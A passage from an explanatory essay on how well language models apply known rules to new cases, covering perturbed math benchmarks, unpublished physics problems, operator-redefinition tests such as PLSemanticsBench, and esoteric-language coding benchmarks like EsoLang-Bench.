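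The experiment cannot support a general claim about language models, because the other models showed no significant drop. They may still have done slightly worse, since 100 templates are too few to detect a small drop. Długosz and colleagues also tested mostly small models from 2024 or earlier and left out the four OpenAI models in the original study.

A second experiment in *GSM-Symbolic* added a clause that has no bearing on the answer, and this produced much larger drops in accuracy. For example, if a librarian shelves 40 books on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of them have torn covers, the librarian has shelved 70 books, but a model that tries to use every number may answer 65. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), such clauses reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent. The model errs in matching the case to the rule, because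 it has to decide which facts count. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine this experiment, so their criticism does not apply to it.

Newer evidence suggests that this weakness has become much less common. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and added distracting text, among other changes. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, performed much worse with the distracting text. The stronger models also handled most changes of wording and format.

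### When a small edit changes the method

Changing the names and numbers in a problem usually leaves the method intact, but a small edit can also make the usual method useless. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) makes each kind of edit separately to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The old reasoning still works after a simple edit but not after a hard one, which may, for example, remove a convenient symmetry or make a number too large for brute force.

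Finding the last digit of 7³ shows how this can happen. Multiplying it out gives 343, so the last digit is 3. Changing the exponent to 5 is a simple edit, since 7⁵ is 16,807, which ends in 7. Changing it to 2026 is a hard edit, although it too replaces only one number. Nobody would multiply out 7²⁰²⁶ by hand, so the solver has to notice that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1. Since 2026 is two more than a multiple of four, the answer is 9.

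If a model does worse after a simple edit, it may have remembered the original problem or made an arithmetic mistake. After a hard edit, the new problem may also be harder for everyone. The wrong answers can help distinguish these explanations. A model probably relied on its memory of the problem if it applies the old method where that no longer works, but not if it finds the right method and then miscalculates.

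Some edits change how a problem must be solved without making it harder. In a familiar puzzle, a snail at the bottom of a 10-metre well climbs 3 metres each day, slips back 2 metres each night, and gets out on the eighth day. If it slips back 3 metres instead, it never gets out, and this answer is easier to work out than the original. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested models on school-level problems with subtle changes to their conditions. Accuracy often fell by more than 60 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high, two of the best reasoning models of early 2025. On the changed problems, the reasoning models did no better than models that answered without a long chain of thought.

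Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found similar failures on edited competition problems and puzzles. The model repeatedly treated the question as mistaken. A person who read that the snail slips back as far as it climbs might also suspect a misprint, so a model that solves a presumed intended version can still be able to apply the changed rule. Its answer is nevertheless wrong for a user who meant what they wrote, and the failure is worse if the response doesn't mention the assumption.

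Average scores can hide this sort of fragility, because a model may handle most edits well and fail badly on a few. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), from November 2026, therefore looks at problems one at a time. It starts with problems that a model solves on every attempt and has several kinds of rewrite for each, such as renaming, distracting text, typing errors and an added premise that makes the problem impossible. If *a*₀ is the accuracy on the original and *a*ᵩ is the accuracy on rewrites of kind φ, the fragility of the problem is the largest drop,

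Δ = max over φ of (*a*₀ − *a*ᵩ).

The problem counts as robust for that model if Δ is at most 0.10, and as "spurious" if Δ is at least 0.25. The measure is demanding because a large drop on one kind of rewrite is enough to make a problem spurious. It is also sensitive to chance, because the largest of several drops tends to be bigger than a typical one even if the model is equally good at every kind of rewrite. This effect is stronger when each accuracy comes from only a few attempts.

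### Physics calculations that nobody had published

Edited problems still resemble their originals. New problems from current research are harder to answer from memory because their answers have never appeared in print. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (September 2025) used such problems from more than 50 physicists and reported "a striking gap" between what models could do and what physics research requires.

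The results were very different a year later. In October 2026, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) set 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. An expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in about a day or less without help from AI. The researchers call them "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning they need known techniques but no new theory. Each is a new case of known rules, and its answer is a number or expression that a model could not plausibly guess.

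Five AI systems attempted all the problems, both with and without web search. They could run code in either case. They solved the following numbers of problems out of 50:

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost about $2.33 per problem. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts checked and found that the errors were in their own solutions and the model's answers were right.

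One problem concerned the Page time, the moment when the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops rising. A published paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions, but this one was in four. The solver had to derive the four-dimensional equations and solve them numerically, because they have no exact solution. That meant approximating the solution near points where the equations break down, then adjusting the starting values until the solution met the conditions at the other end. One of the earlier paper's authors needed about a day. With web search, Gemini and GLM found the published formulas but used them unchanged, although they are valid only in five dimensions. This is the same mistake as using an old method after a hard edit.

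The scores without web search help to separate recall from application. Many of the problems rely on detailed formulas from the research literature, which the models usually had to supply from memory. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the literature. The top two models therefore relied heavily on recall, but recall alone could not have produced the answers. The weaker models had memorized much of the same material and did far worse.

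Scores on a more conventional test also give little idea of how far apart the two models are. On *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, GPT-6 Astra has an updated score of 90.4 per cent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 88.2 per cent. On the unpublished research problems, with web search, they scored 98 and 54 per cent. The research problems are harder and longer as well as newer, so the difference between the two sets of results doesn't measure memorization.

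Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once in each condition. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of 50 problems correctly, so its true success rate on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 to nearly 100 per cent. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the researchers cannot rule out that a few answers leaked. *TheoPhysEval* used different problems from *CritPt* and gave models tools that most earlier tests did not allow, so the change since 2025 comes from better tools and different questions as well as better models. Chandra and colleagues judged their own problems to be more advanced on average, however, so easier questions are unlikely to explain the higher scores.

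With web search, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which no other model solved either. The task was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution did not strictly follow the question's terms. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra missed three more problems and wrongly declared two of them impossible.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has had a similar reversal. In November 2024 the research organization Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems whose answers are exact numbers too long to guess. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), written by a contributor to its hardest tier, reports that models at first solved about 2 per cent of the problems. In April 2025 their scores on the hardest tier were indistinguishable from zero. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached 90 per cent, and OpenAI's latest models had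 scored slightly higher.

Somebody had solved all of those problems before, even if the solutions were private, whereas an open problem has no solution for a model to have seen. In 2026, AI settled one such problem, Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row with gaps of one unit give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a large square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2*n*. If neighbouring grid points are instead a fifth of a unit apart, a point well inside the grid has twelve others exactly one unit away. Four are five steps along its row or column, and eight are three steps in one direction and four in the other. Each pair involves two points, so a large grid has almost 6*n* pairs.

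Better choices of spacing raise this multiple without limit as *n* grows, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, so for some fixed ε > 0 there are arrangements with more than *n*^(1+ε) pairs for arbitrarily large *n*. The Decoder reported at the time that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

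Chandra and colleagues also list the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among those AI has solved. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The question was whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that some quantity such as the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI released a proof of blow-up on 8 September 2026, along with a formal version that a computer can check line by line.

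A long proof consists largely of applying known definitions and theorems to objects that nobody has considered before, and one false step can ruin it. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the people who prompted the systems had no formal training in mathematics, so the expertise did not always come from them. Together with the physics results, these proofs show that language models can apply known theory to at least some new cases.

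Published proofs provide much less evidence about reliability, because a company can let a model try many approaches, discard the failures and publish the one proof that passes a check. The smallest model in Liu and colleagues' experiment solved 98 per cent of its three-digit sums when it was allowed many attempts at each and only one had to be correct. Published proofs also don't show how many other problems a model tried and failed to solve.

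### Small changes that still cause errors

A model can do advanced mathematics and still make mistakes in simple arithmetic. In *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models to add pairs of decimal numbers and write only the answer. They used 100 random pairs for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers got longer, and most models already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits.

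Many of these errors came from carrying wrongly when a column added up to 9 or 10, just below or at the point where a carry is due. The mistakes looked largely independent, so if a model gets each such column wrong with probability *p*, it gets all *n* of them right with probability about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A random 100-digit sum has about 19 of these columns, so an error rate of 2 per cent per column would make nearly a third of the sums wrong. In other errors, the model shifted one of the numbers sideways before adding. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, probably because it reads long numbers in groups of three digits.

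The test used an unaltered rule, and the models had certainly learned to add. The weakness is in applying the rule, and running code mostly removes it. Gemini 2.5 Pro made few mistakes when it could run programs, and most of those came from not using the tool or copying the result incorrectly.

Code helps less when the model has misread the problem. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) gives an example from Boolean algebra, in which every variable is either true or false. Normally, *AB* means "*A* and *B*", and *A* + *B* means "*A* or *B*". The prompt redefined *AB* to mean *A* + *B* and asked for a simpler form of *AB* + *A′B*, where *A′* means "not *A*". Under the new definition, the expression is always true because it joins *A* and *A′* with "or". GPT and Gemini models answered *B*, which is correct under the usual definition. A third model followed the new definition.

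An error by Claude Opus 5.5 in *TheoPhysEval* suggests that much stronger models can still do something similar. One prompt specified the initial data for a calculation. With web search, Opus found a relevant paper and used the paper's initial data instead, so its answer was wrong. Without web search, it used the values in the prompt.

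## Running programs whose operators have been redefined

The Boolean algebra problem changed the meaning of one symbol in one question. With a programming language, a tester can make such changes across hundreds of programs, and an ordinary computer can compute the right answers. Redefined symbols also occur in real software. Python, C++ and several other languages let programmers give "+" a new meaning for their own kinds of object, including subtraction.

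*PLSemanticsBench* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 11 models could run programs by following rules printed in the prompt, including rules that gave familiar operators new meanings. It appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 as *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. "Priors" here means the habits a model learned in training.

### How formal rules run a program

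The formal semantics of a programming language is a set of precise rules for what each part of a program does when it runs. Thimmaiah and colleagues used a small language that resembles C, with variables, "if" and "while" but no functions or lists. They wrote its rules in two styles. The more detailed one, small-step semantics, divides a run into the smallest possible steps. Slightly simplified, its rule for addition is:

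```
    v3 = v1 + v2
--------------------
⟨v1 + v2, σ⟩  →  v3
```

The part below the line is a step, and the part above it is the condition for taking that step. The letter σ (sigma) stands for the program's state, which is the current value of every variable. If both sides of a "+" are already numbers, *v1* and *v2*, the rule replaces the whole expression with their sum, *v3*. The plus sign below the line is a symbol in the program's text, and it gets its meaning from the one above the line, which is ordinary addition.

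Consider a program of two lines, `x = 7;` and `y = x + 3;`, in which both variables start at 0. It runs like this:

| Rule applied | Still to run | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | `x = 7; y = x + 3;` | 0 | 0 |
| Store a number in a variable | `y = x + 3;` | 7 | 0 |
| Look up a variable | `y = 7 + 3;` | 7 | 0 |
| Add two numbers | `y = 10;` | 7 | 0 |
| Store a number in a variable | nothing | 7 | 10 |

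The full set has 78 rules. Some of them only determine which part of an expression comes next, and the table leaves those out.

The tester exchanges plus and minus by keeping the step below the line and changing the condition above it to *v3* = *v1* − *v2*. The same program now ends with *y* = 4, and a model that reads "+" in the usual way will answer 10. Thimmaiah and colleagues also exchanged multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or", all at the same time.

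Their other alteration replaced the operators, and keywords such as "while", with unfamiliar symbols. If ★ stands for addition, the second line becomes `y = x ★ 3;`, the rule describes what happens to *v1* ★ *v2*, and *y* is 10 again. The symbols came from the Caucasian Albanian script, which fell out of use centuries ago.

### Whether the models could read the rules

A model might fail these tests simply because it cannot read the notation, so the researchers first checked this with five-option multiple-choice questions. The model had to pick either the formal rule that matched a plain description or the description that matched a rule. Most of the wrong options were similar to the right one. For the addition rule, they could include the rules for working out the left or right side of the "+" first.

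Most models scored close to 100 per cent, whether the rules gave operators their usual meanings, swapped those meanings or used unfamiliar symbols. The main exceptions were GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, which scored only about 80 to 90 per cent when choosing among small-step rules. Both models tended to confuse neighbouring rules for the same operator.

Picking one rule out of five is much easier than applying dozens of them in the right order, so the check doesn't show that the models understood the whole system. But it does make it unlikely that they failed later because they couldn't read the notation.

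### Short programs

The main test used 162 short programs, which the researchers adapted from human solutions to programming exercises. They gave the variables random names so that a name like "total" could not reveal the purpose. The median program had 19 lines and took 20 steps to run. The model had to give the final value of every variable, and one wrong value made the whole answer wrong.

When the operators keep their usual meanings, a model can score highly without using the rules. GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 100 per cent even when the prompt contained no rules, presumably because the language is so much like C. The altered versions are therefore a better test of whether a model uses the rules. The results below are percentages of programs correct. "K" is the second style of rules, which takes larger steps and needs only one rule for addition.

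| Model | Usual (K) | Exchanged (K) | Unfamiliar (K) | Usual (small-step) | Exchanged (small-step) | Unfamiliar (small-step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, with chain of thought | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DS-Llama 70B | 88 | 2 | 58 | 89 | 2 | 59 |
| DS-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
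| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

DS-Llama 70B and DS-Qwen 32B are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to reason at length. Under the K rules, DS-Llama ran about 143 of the 162 programs correctly when the operators had their usual meanings and about 94 when they were written with unfamiliar symbols, but only about 3 when their meanings were exchanged.

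This contrast is the best evidence for what went wrong. The exchange did far more damage than the unfamiliar symbols, even though the unfamiliar symbols replace the keywords as well and the model has to look up every one. If the difficulty lay in consulting the rules, the unfamiliar symbols should have done more damage. In the exchange, each symbol already has a meaning the model knows, and that meaning interferes with the one in the prompt. For example, 7 + 3 suggests 10 straight away, whereas nothing about 7 ★ 3 suggests an answer until the model finds the rule.

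The failure is more striking because the prompt also contained a worked example. The example's template fills in whichever symbol currently stands for addition, so with the operators exchanged, the example would have set *a* to 10 and *b* to 23 and given *a* − *b* as 33.

The size of the gap is only a rough measure of interference. A model can sometimes guess what an unfamiliar symbol means from its surroundings, since a mark between a loop counter and the number 1 is probably a plus. Some of DS-Llama's 58 per cent may come from such guesses. The researchers also tested whether the rare letters hurt the models by splitting into several tokens each. They reran GPT-4o-mini with single-token symbols and its scores fell slightly, so long token sequences don't explain the failures with unfamiliar symbols.

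Writing out the steps did not help models override the operators' familiar meanings. Under the K rules, a chain of thought raised Llama-3.3's score from 29 to 75 per cent when the operators had their usual meanings. When the operators were exchanged, the score went from 4 to 3 per cent, and the model still ran the programs with the wrong operators.

### The models that followed the new rules

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model in mid-2025, lost little accuracy when the operators' meanings were exchanged. It scored 97 to 98 per cent, getting about three to five of the 162 programs wrong. GPT-5-mini scored 79 per cent on the exchanged operators under both styles of rules, but 94 to 99 per cent with unfamiliar symbols.

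A model could score this well on the altered leap-year rule by ignoring the change, but it could not do so here. A model that ignored the change would still solve any program that gives the same result under both sets of meanings, and DS-Llama solved only 2 per cent, so there can be very few such programs. Gemini must therefore have applied the new meanings in almost every program. Its result is as informative as DS-Llama's, because it shows that a language model can set aside a very strong habit for the length of a short program.

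*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* concludes in its abstract that current models "often rely on pretrained lexical associations" instead of systematically following the rules they are given. This fairly describes most of the 11 models, but it is too strong for Gemini on short programs and partly too strong for GPT-5-mini, which followed the exchange about four times out of five. The conference's plain-language summary does mention that one model stayed reliable.

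A model's score can depend heavily on how the tester writes the rules. With exchanged operators, QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, solved 71 per cent of the programs under the K rules and 7 per cent under the small-step rules. o3-mini did better under the small-step rules, solving 63 per cent against 41 per cent under the K rules. Repeated runs of the same model usually differed by only a point or two, so these gaps are not chance. A very low score under one notation therefore doesn't prove that a model can't override a familiar meaning.

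Another of the researchers' tasks helps to locate the error. The model had to list, in order, the rules needed to carry out a single statement. Under the K rules, exchanging the operators lowered DS-Qwen's score on this task from 79 to 66 per cent, while its score for the final values of whole programs fell from 93 to 21. A model can often find the rule for "+" by matching the symbol, without working out what 7 + 3 now equals. The models may therefore often have found the right rule but failed to execute it, calculating in the usual way instead. The comparison is imperfect because a whole program offers many more chances for error than a single statement.

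### The same interference with words

Experiments on ordinary words have found similar interference. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) adapted the Stroop test, in which people find it hard to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. In one item, the prompt gave "doctor" the meaning "forest", and the researchers measured how strongly the model still favoured "hospital". In most of the word groups they tested, the interference was greater when the model ordinarily favoured the familiar word more strongly. A model that gives the requested answer may still assign extra probability to the familiar one, which a test that counts only correct answers would miss.

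A redefinition can also have less effect as the text goes on. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), a single sentence placed after the redefinition could preserve its effect, weaken it or reverse it. Programs with exchanged operators may be hard for models because the code after the redefinition looks exactly like ordinary code, which may weaken the redefinition's effect. However, neither experiment used programs, so this is a guess about why the models failed.

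### Larger programs

Thimmaiah and colleagues gave their three best models two more sets of 165 programs each. For one set, a language model translated solutions from a programming competition website. For the other, a program called a fuzzer generated code at random, with deeply nested loops and conditions that no person would write. The ranges below cover both styles of rules.

| Programs | Median lines | Median steps | Model | Usual | Exchanged | Unfamiliar |
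|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 19 | 20 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99–100% | 97–98% | 94–100% |
| | | | GPT-5-mini | 99–100% | 79% | 94–99% |
| Translated | 106 | 180 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 85–87% | 91–93% |
| | | | GPT-5-mini | 95–96% | 65–76% | 86–90% |
| Generated | 794 | 190 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 26–39% | 47–49% |
| | | | GPT-5-mini | 51–55% | 14–17% | 23% |

On the generated programs, scores fell even when the operators kept their usual meanings, so part of the difficulty is unrelated to redefinition. But Gemini's ability to follow the new meanings did not carry over to this large, complicated code. Exchanging the operators' meanings lowered its scores by another 30 to 43 points, compared with 1 to 3 points on the short programs.

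The number of steps cannot explain this by itself, because the translated programs run for almost as many steps as the generated ones and Gemini still solved most of them. Much of the code in a generated program never runs, and the model has to work out which parts do. Which parts run depends on comparisons such as "<", which the exchange reverses. If the model uses the usual meaning even once, it can follow the wrong part of the program, and everything after that may be wrong too.

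Scoring whole programs also makes the results look worse than scoring each variable separately would. When the operators were exchanged, Gemini gave the right final value for 53 to 71 per cent of the variables in a typical generated program. It was following the new rules some of the time, even in programs that counted as failures.

### Writing down every step

The hardest task used the short programs again and required a full trace, which lists every rule in order and the state after each step. Only four models produced a completely correct trace. Gemini did best, at 25 per cent under the K rules and 32 to 35 per cent under the small-step rules.

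Gemini did no worse with exchanged operators than with the usual ones, so these low scores are not evidence of interference. It also gave the right final values for nearly all of these programs, so it could run them even though it could not write out the required trace. A trace is wrong if it omits even one rule, and errors build up as it gets longer.

The required format also depended partly on a convention that a model had to pick up from the prompt's small-step example. The example lists the rule for evaluating a loop's condition once, although a strict reading of the rules uses it twice, first to look up the variable and then to make the comparison. Gemini listed the small-step rules for single statements correctly at least 94 per cent of the time, so it had mostly learned the convention, but an occasional error is enough to spoil a 20-step trace. The 35 per cent measures exact record-keeping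 more than the ability to follow a redefined rule.

### Predicting whether a program will fail

A simpler task avoids long answers. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, asked models only whether a program would run successfully or stop with an error, and which rule any error broke. They took 491 of the earlier programs and made five faulty versions of each. The faults were division by zero, a remainder operation with a divisor of zero, an undeclared variable, and the loop commands "break" and "continue" outside a loop. The study tested only open models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families, so it didn't include Gemini or GPT-5-mini.

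On the short programs, the order of difficulty appeared to reverse, with a median drop of 19 points for exchanged operators and 32 for unfamiliar symbols. Marinov and colleagues treat both drops as signs that models rely on habits from training. However, exchanging operators matters much less in this task than in predicting final values, and the two drops are not comparable.

Of the five faults, only division by zero involves an operator that the exchange affects. The exchange does not change the symbol for remainders, "break", "continue" or the way a program declares variables. Since each program appears once in valid form and once with each fault, a model that ignored the exchange could still be right about five programs in six, or 83 per cent. No model scored above 81 per cent on the short programs with exchanged operators. The three strongest fell from 97–99 per cent to 71–81 per cent,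 roughly as expected if they had ignored the exchange.

The models' mistakes fit this explanation. When multiplication and division are exchanged, a division by zero looks like a harmless multiplication by zero. Marinov and colleagues found that models were less accurate on this fault when the operators were exchanged, and that two of the strongest models most often erred by judging a faulty program valid. Researchers could test the explanation directly by using only faults that depend on exchanged operators.

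Unfamiliar symbols, by contrast, replace "break" and "continue" too. A model that doesn't connect the new symbols with these commands cannot detect when they are misplaced, and accuracy on these two faults fell more than on the others. This probably explains much of the larger median drop. DS-Qwen 32B, the most accurate model overall, still did worse with exchanged operators than with unfamiliar symbols. Under the K rules it scored 99 per cent with the usual meanings, 77 with exchanged operators and 98 with unfamiliar symbols.

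Large programs remained difficult even though the answer was short. On the generated programs, DS-Qwen's three scores were 89, 58 and 68 per cent. Some errors were slight. In one five-line program, the model correctly recognized a remainder after division by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, which counted as a complete failure.

### What remains untested in late 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on the leading models of 2026. The nearest recent results come from *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026), which tests how well models can work out what real-world code does. A score of 100 means finding every correct fact and reporting no false ones. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 72.9 and GPT-5.4 averaged 60.0. These models evidently still made mistakes about ordinary code, but we can't tell from the scores how they would handle code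 in which plus and minus are swapped.

Thimmaiah and colleagues obtained their correct answers from conventional software that applied the K rules. A model that can run code could try to do the task the same way, by writing an interpreter from the rules in the prompt. It would then have to read "+" as subtraction only once, while writing the interpreter, instead of every time the symbol appeared in an 800-line program.

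## Writing programs in rarely used languages

A model running a program applies the language's rules in an order that the program determines, but to write one it has to find a series of steps whose combined effect is right. Most tests of this skill use popular languages such as Python, so a model may have seen a similar program in training. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five esoteric languages, which people create as jokes or experiments and seldom use for practical work. In the paper's first version, from March 2026, models failed almost every problem. By June, the best AI systems with tools were solving nearly all the problems in four of these languages, often by writing Python programs that produced the required code.

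### Eight commands

Brainfuck, which Urban Müller created in 1993, has eight commands. A program works on a row of numbered cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255 that starts at 0. A pointer marks the current cell, starting with cell 0.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | Move the pointer one cell right or left |
| `+` and `-` | Add 1 to the current cell or subtract 1 from it |
| `,` and `.` | Read one character into the current cell, or print the cell as a character |
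| `[` and `]` | Repeat the commands in between until the current cell is 0 |

The program `++>+++[<+>-]<` adds 2 and 3:

| Commands | Cell 0 | Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| `++` | 2 | 0 |
| `>+++` | 2 | 3 |
| `[<+>-]`, first time | 3 | 2 |
| second time | 4 | 1 |
| third time | 5 | 0 |

The loop then stops because cell 1 is 0, and the last `<` returns the pointer to cell 0, which holds the answer.

The reader has now seen every command in the language. But adding a `.` to the end would not print "5", because computers store characters as numbers and the digit 5 is character 53. Sharma and Chopra reproduce `,>,[<+>-]<.`, a model's first attempt at a program that reads two whole numbers and prints their sum. Given "5 7", it reads the 5 (character 53) and the space (character 32), adds them, and prints character 85, "U", without ever reading the 7.

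The whole task takes one line in Python, but a correct program in this language has to skip the space, detect any minus signs and convert characters to numbers. One of the tests is 999 + 1, and neither 999 nor the answer fits in a cell, which holds at most 255. The program therefore has to spread each number over several cells, for example one per digit, and carry between them. Someone who knows the eight commands could work all of this out, but only with a lot of effort.

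### What the benchmark found

The benchmark has 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Besides Brainfuck, the languages are Befunge-98, in which a program is a grid that the computer can read in four directions; Whitespace, which uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks; Unlambda, which has functions but no variables; and Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays. The prompt included documentation for the language, so this was a rule-supplied test. A program counted as correct only if its output was exactly right in all six test cases.

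GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than nine, or 11.2 per cent, even when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the results. Every solved problem came from the easiest level. The best scores are listed here with the number of projects tagged with each language on GitHub, a website where programmers share code:

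| Language | Tagged projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

It is unclear which models some of these scores describe. The revised version, from May 2026, lists the same single-attempt scores for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 that Sharma and Chopra gave in March for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Three newer models are very unlikely to match every score by chance.

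Most of the failed Brainfuck programs were valid but gave the wrong output. In these cases, the models could write legal code but could not combine the commands into a working solution. In Whitespace, by contrast, the interpreter (the software that runs the programs) rejected every attempt.

Sharma and Chopra also tried putting three solved programs in the prompt. They report an average gain of 0.8 points, but their published scores imply a gain of only 0.25 points, or 5 extra solutions in 2,000 attempts. They conclude that examples don't help much when a model has seen little of a language in training.

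The examples make this result hard to interpret. All of them were solutions to problems in the benchmark, so a model could have solved three problems in each language by copying. Yet no model solved any in Whitespace. In a failed attempt that Sharma and Chopra reproduce, the model surrounded its program with visible text. Whitespace is supposed to ignore visible characters, but their interpreter rejected them. The extra spaces and line breaks in that text would probably have broken the program anyway. The score of zero in Whitespace may therefore be due as much to the format of the answers as to a failure to learn the language.

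### Rare languages that are also hard

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to the shortage of training data. One objection is that these languages are difficult as well as rare. According to the Esolang wiki's *Esoteric programming language*, some people design such languages "to be hard to program in". A problem that is easy in Python may therefore be a different and much harder problem in Brainfuck.

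The scores by language support this objection. Befunge-98 has fewer tagged projects than Whitespace and far fewer than Brainfuck, yet it has the highest score. It has commands for reading and printing whole numbers, so the five characters `&&+.@` read two numbers, add them, print the sum and stop. They also print a space after the sum, which an exact test may mark as wrong. The same task takes much more work in Brainfuck. With only five languages and a rough count of projects, the comparison cannot rule out an effect of rarity, but rarity alone doesn't explain the order of the scores.

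In an appendix, Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone does not usually make the best models fail so badly. They point out that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries, and that models remain accurate in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. They also cite an experiment in which models had to recognize a property of mathematical functions. As the functions became more deeply nested, scores fell gradually from about 1.0 to 0.2, with no sudden drop to zero.

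The mathematical successes show that models can do some very hard things, but they don't show that writing Brainfuck is easy for them. Rust is a practical language, so it differs from Brainfuck in design as well as in popularity. A fall from 1.0 to 0.2 suggests that models can fail at long, intricate tasks even when nothing about them is rare. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that settling the question would require an invented language of matched complexity, with researchers controlling how much of it appears in a model's training data.

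*LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a rare language designed for practical use in symbolic algebra. Without documentation, no model wrote a single valid program on two of the three test sets. Rarity can evidently prevent a model from writing even legal code, but these models weren't given the rules, so the failure was in retrieving them.

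One of the *EsoLang-Bench* researchers wrote solutions to most of the problems using the same documentation, which shows that a determined person can do it. But the researcher could run each program and correct it, and the team did not measure how well people do under the models' conditions.

### Giving the models tools

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, used the same problems to test coding agents. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it edit files, run commands and continue working after it sees the results. The two studies differed in several ways:

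| | *EsoLang-Bench*, main test | Study of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda |
| Tools | None | Files, commands and an interpreter |
| Attempts | One, or one and up to five revisions | Unlimited trial runs and three submissions |
| Feedback | Inputs, expected outputs and actual outputs | Results of the agent's own tests, and the number of hidden tests passed |
| Earlier work | Not available for later problems | Saved files available for later problems |

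Unlambda was left out because its interpreter was slow. The main test of *EsoLang-Bench* gave more feedback in one way than the agents received, because it revealed the test cases after a failed attempt. The agents had to write their own test cases, but they could run as many as they liked and reuse code that worked.

They solved the following numbers of problems out of 80:

| Agent's model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
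|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |

Sharma and colleagues ran two more sessions for each agent and language, and the number of problems solved never varied by more than two. The agents' results differed much more than on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in Python projects, where all six models score between 73 and 80 per cent. Skill in a familiar language is evidently a poor guide to how well an agent will do in a rarely used one.

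Access to an interpreter does not fully explain the improvement since March. The project page for *EsoLang-Bench* reports that OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-5.2, could already use one and still solved only 13.8 per cent of the Brainfuck problems. The later agents used newer models and a different protocol, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, but GPT-5.4 scored so close to the maximum under the later protocol that they could barely improve on it.

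### Programs that write programs

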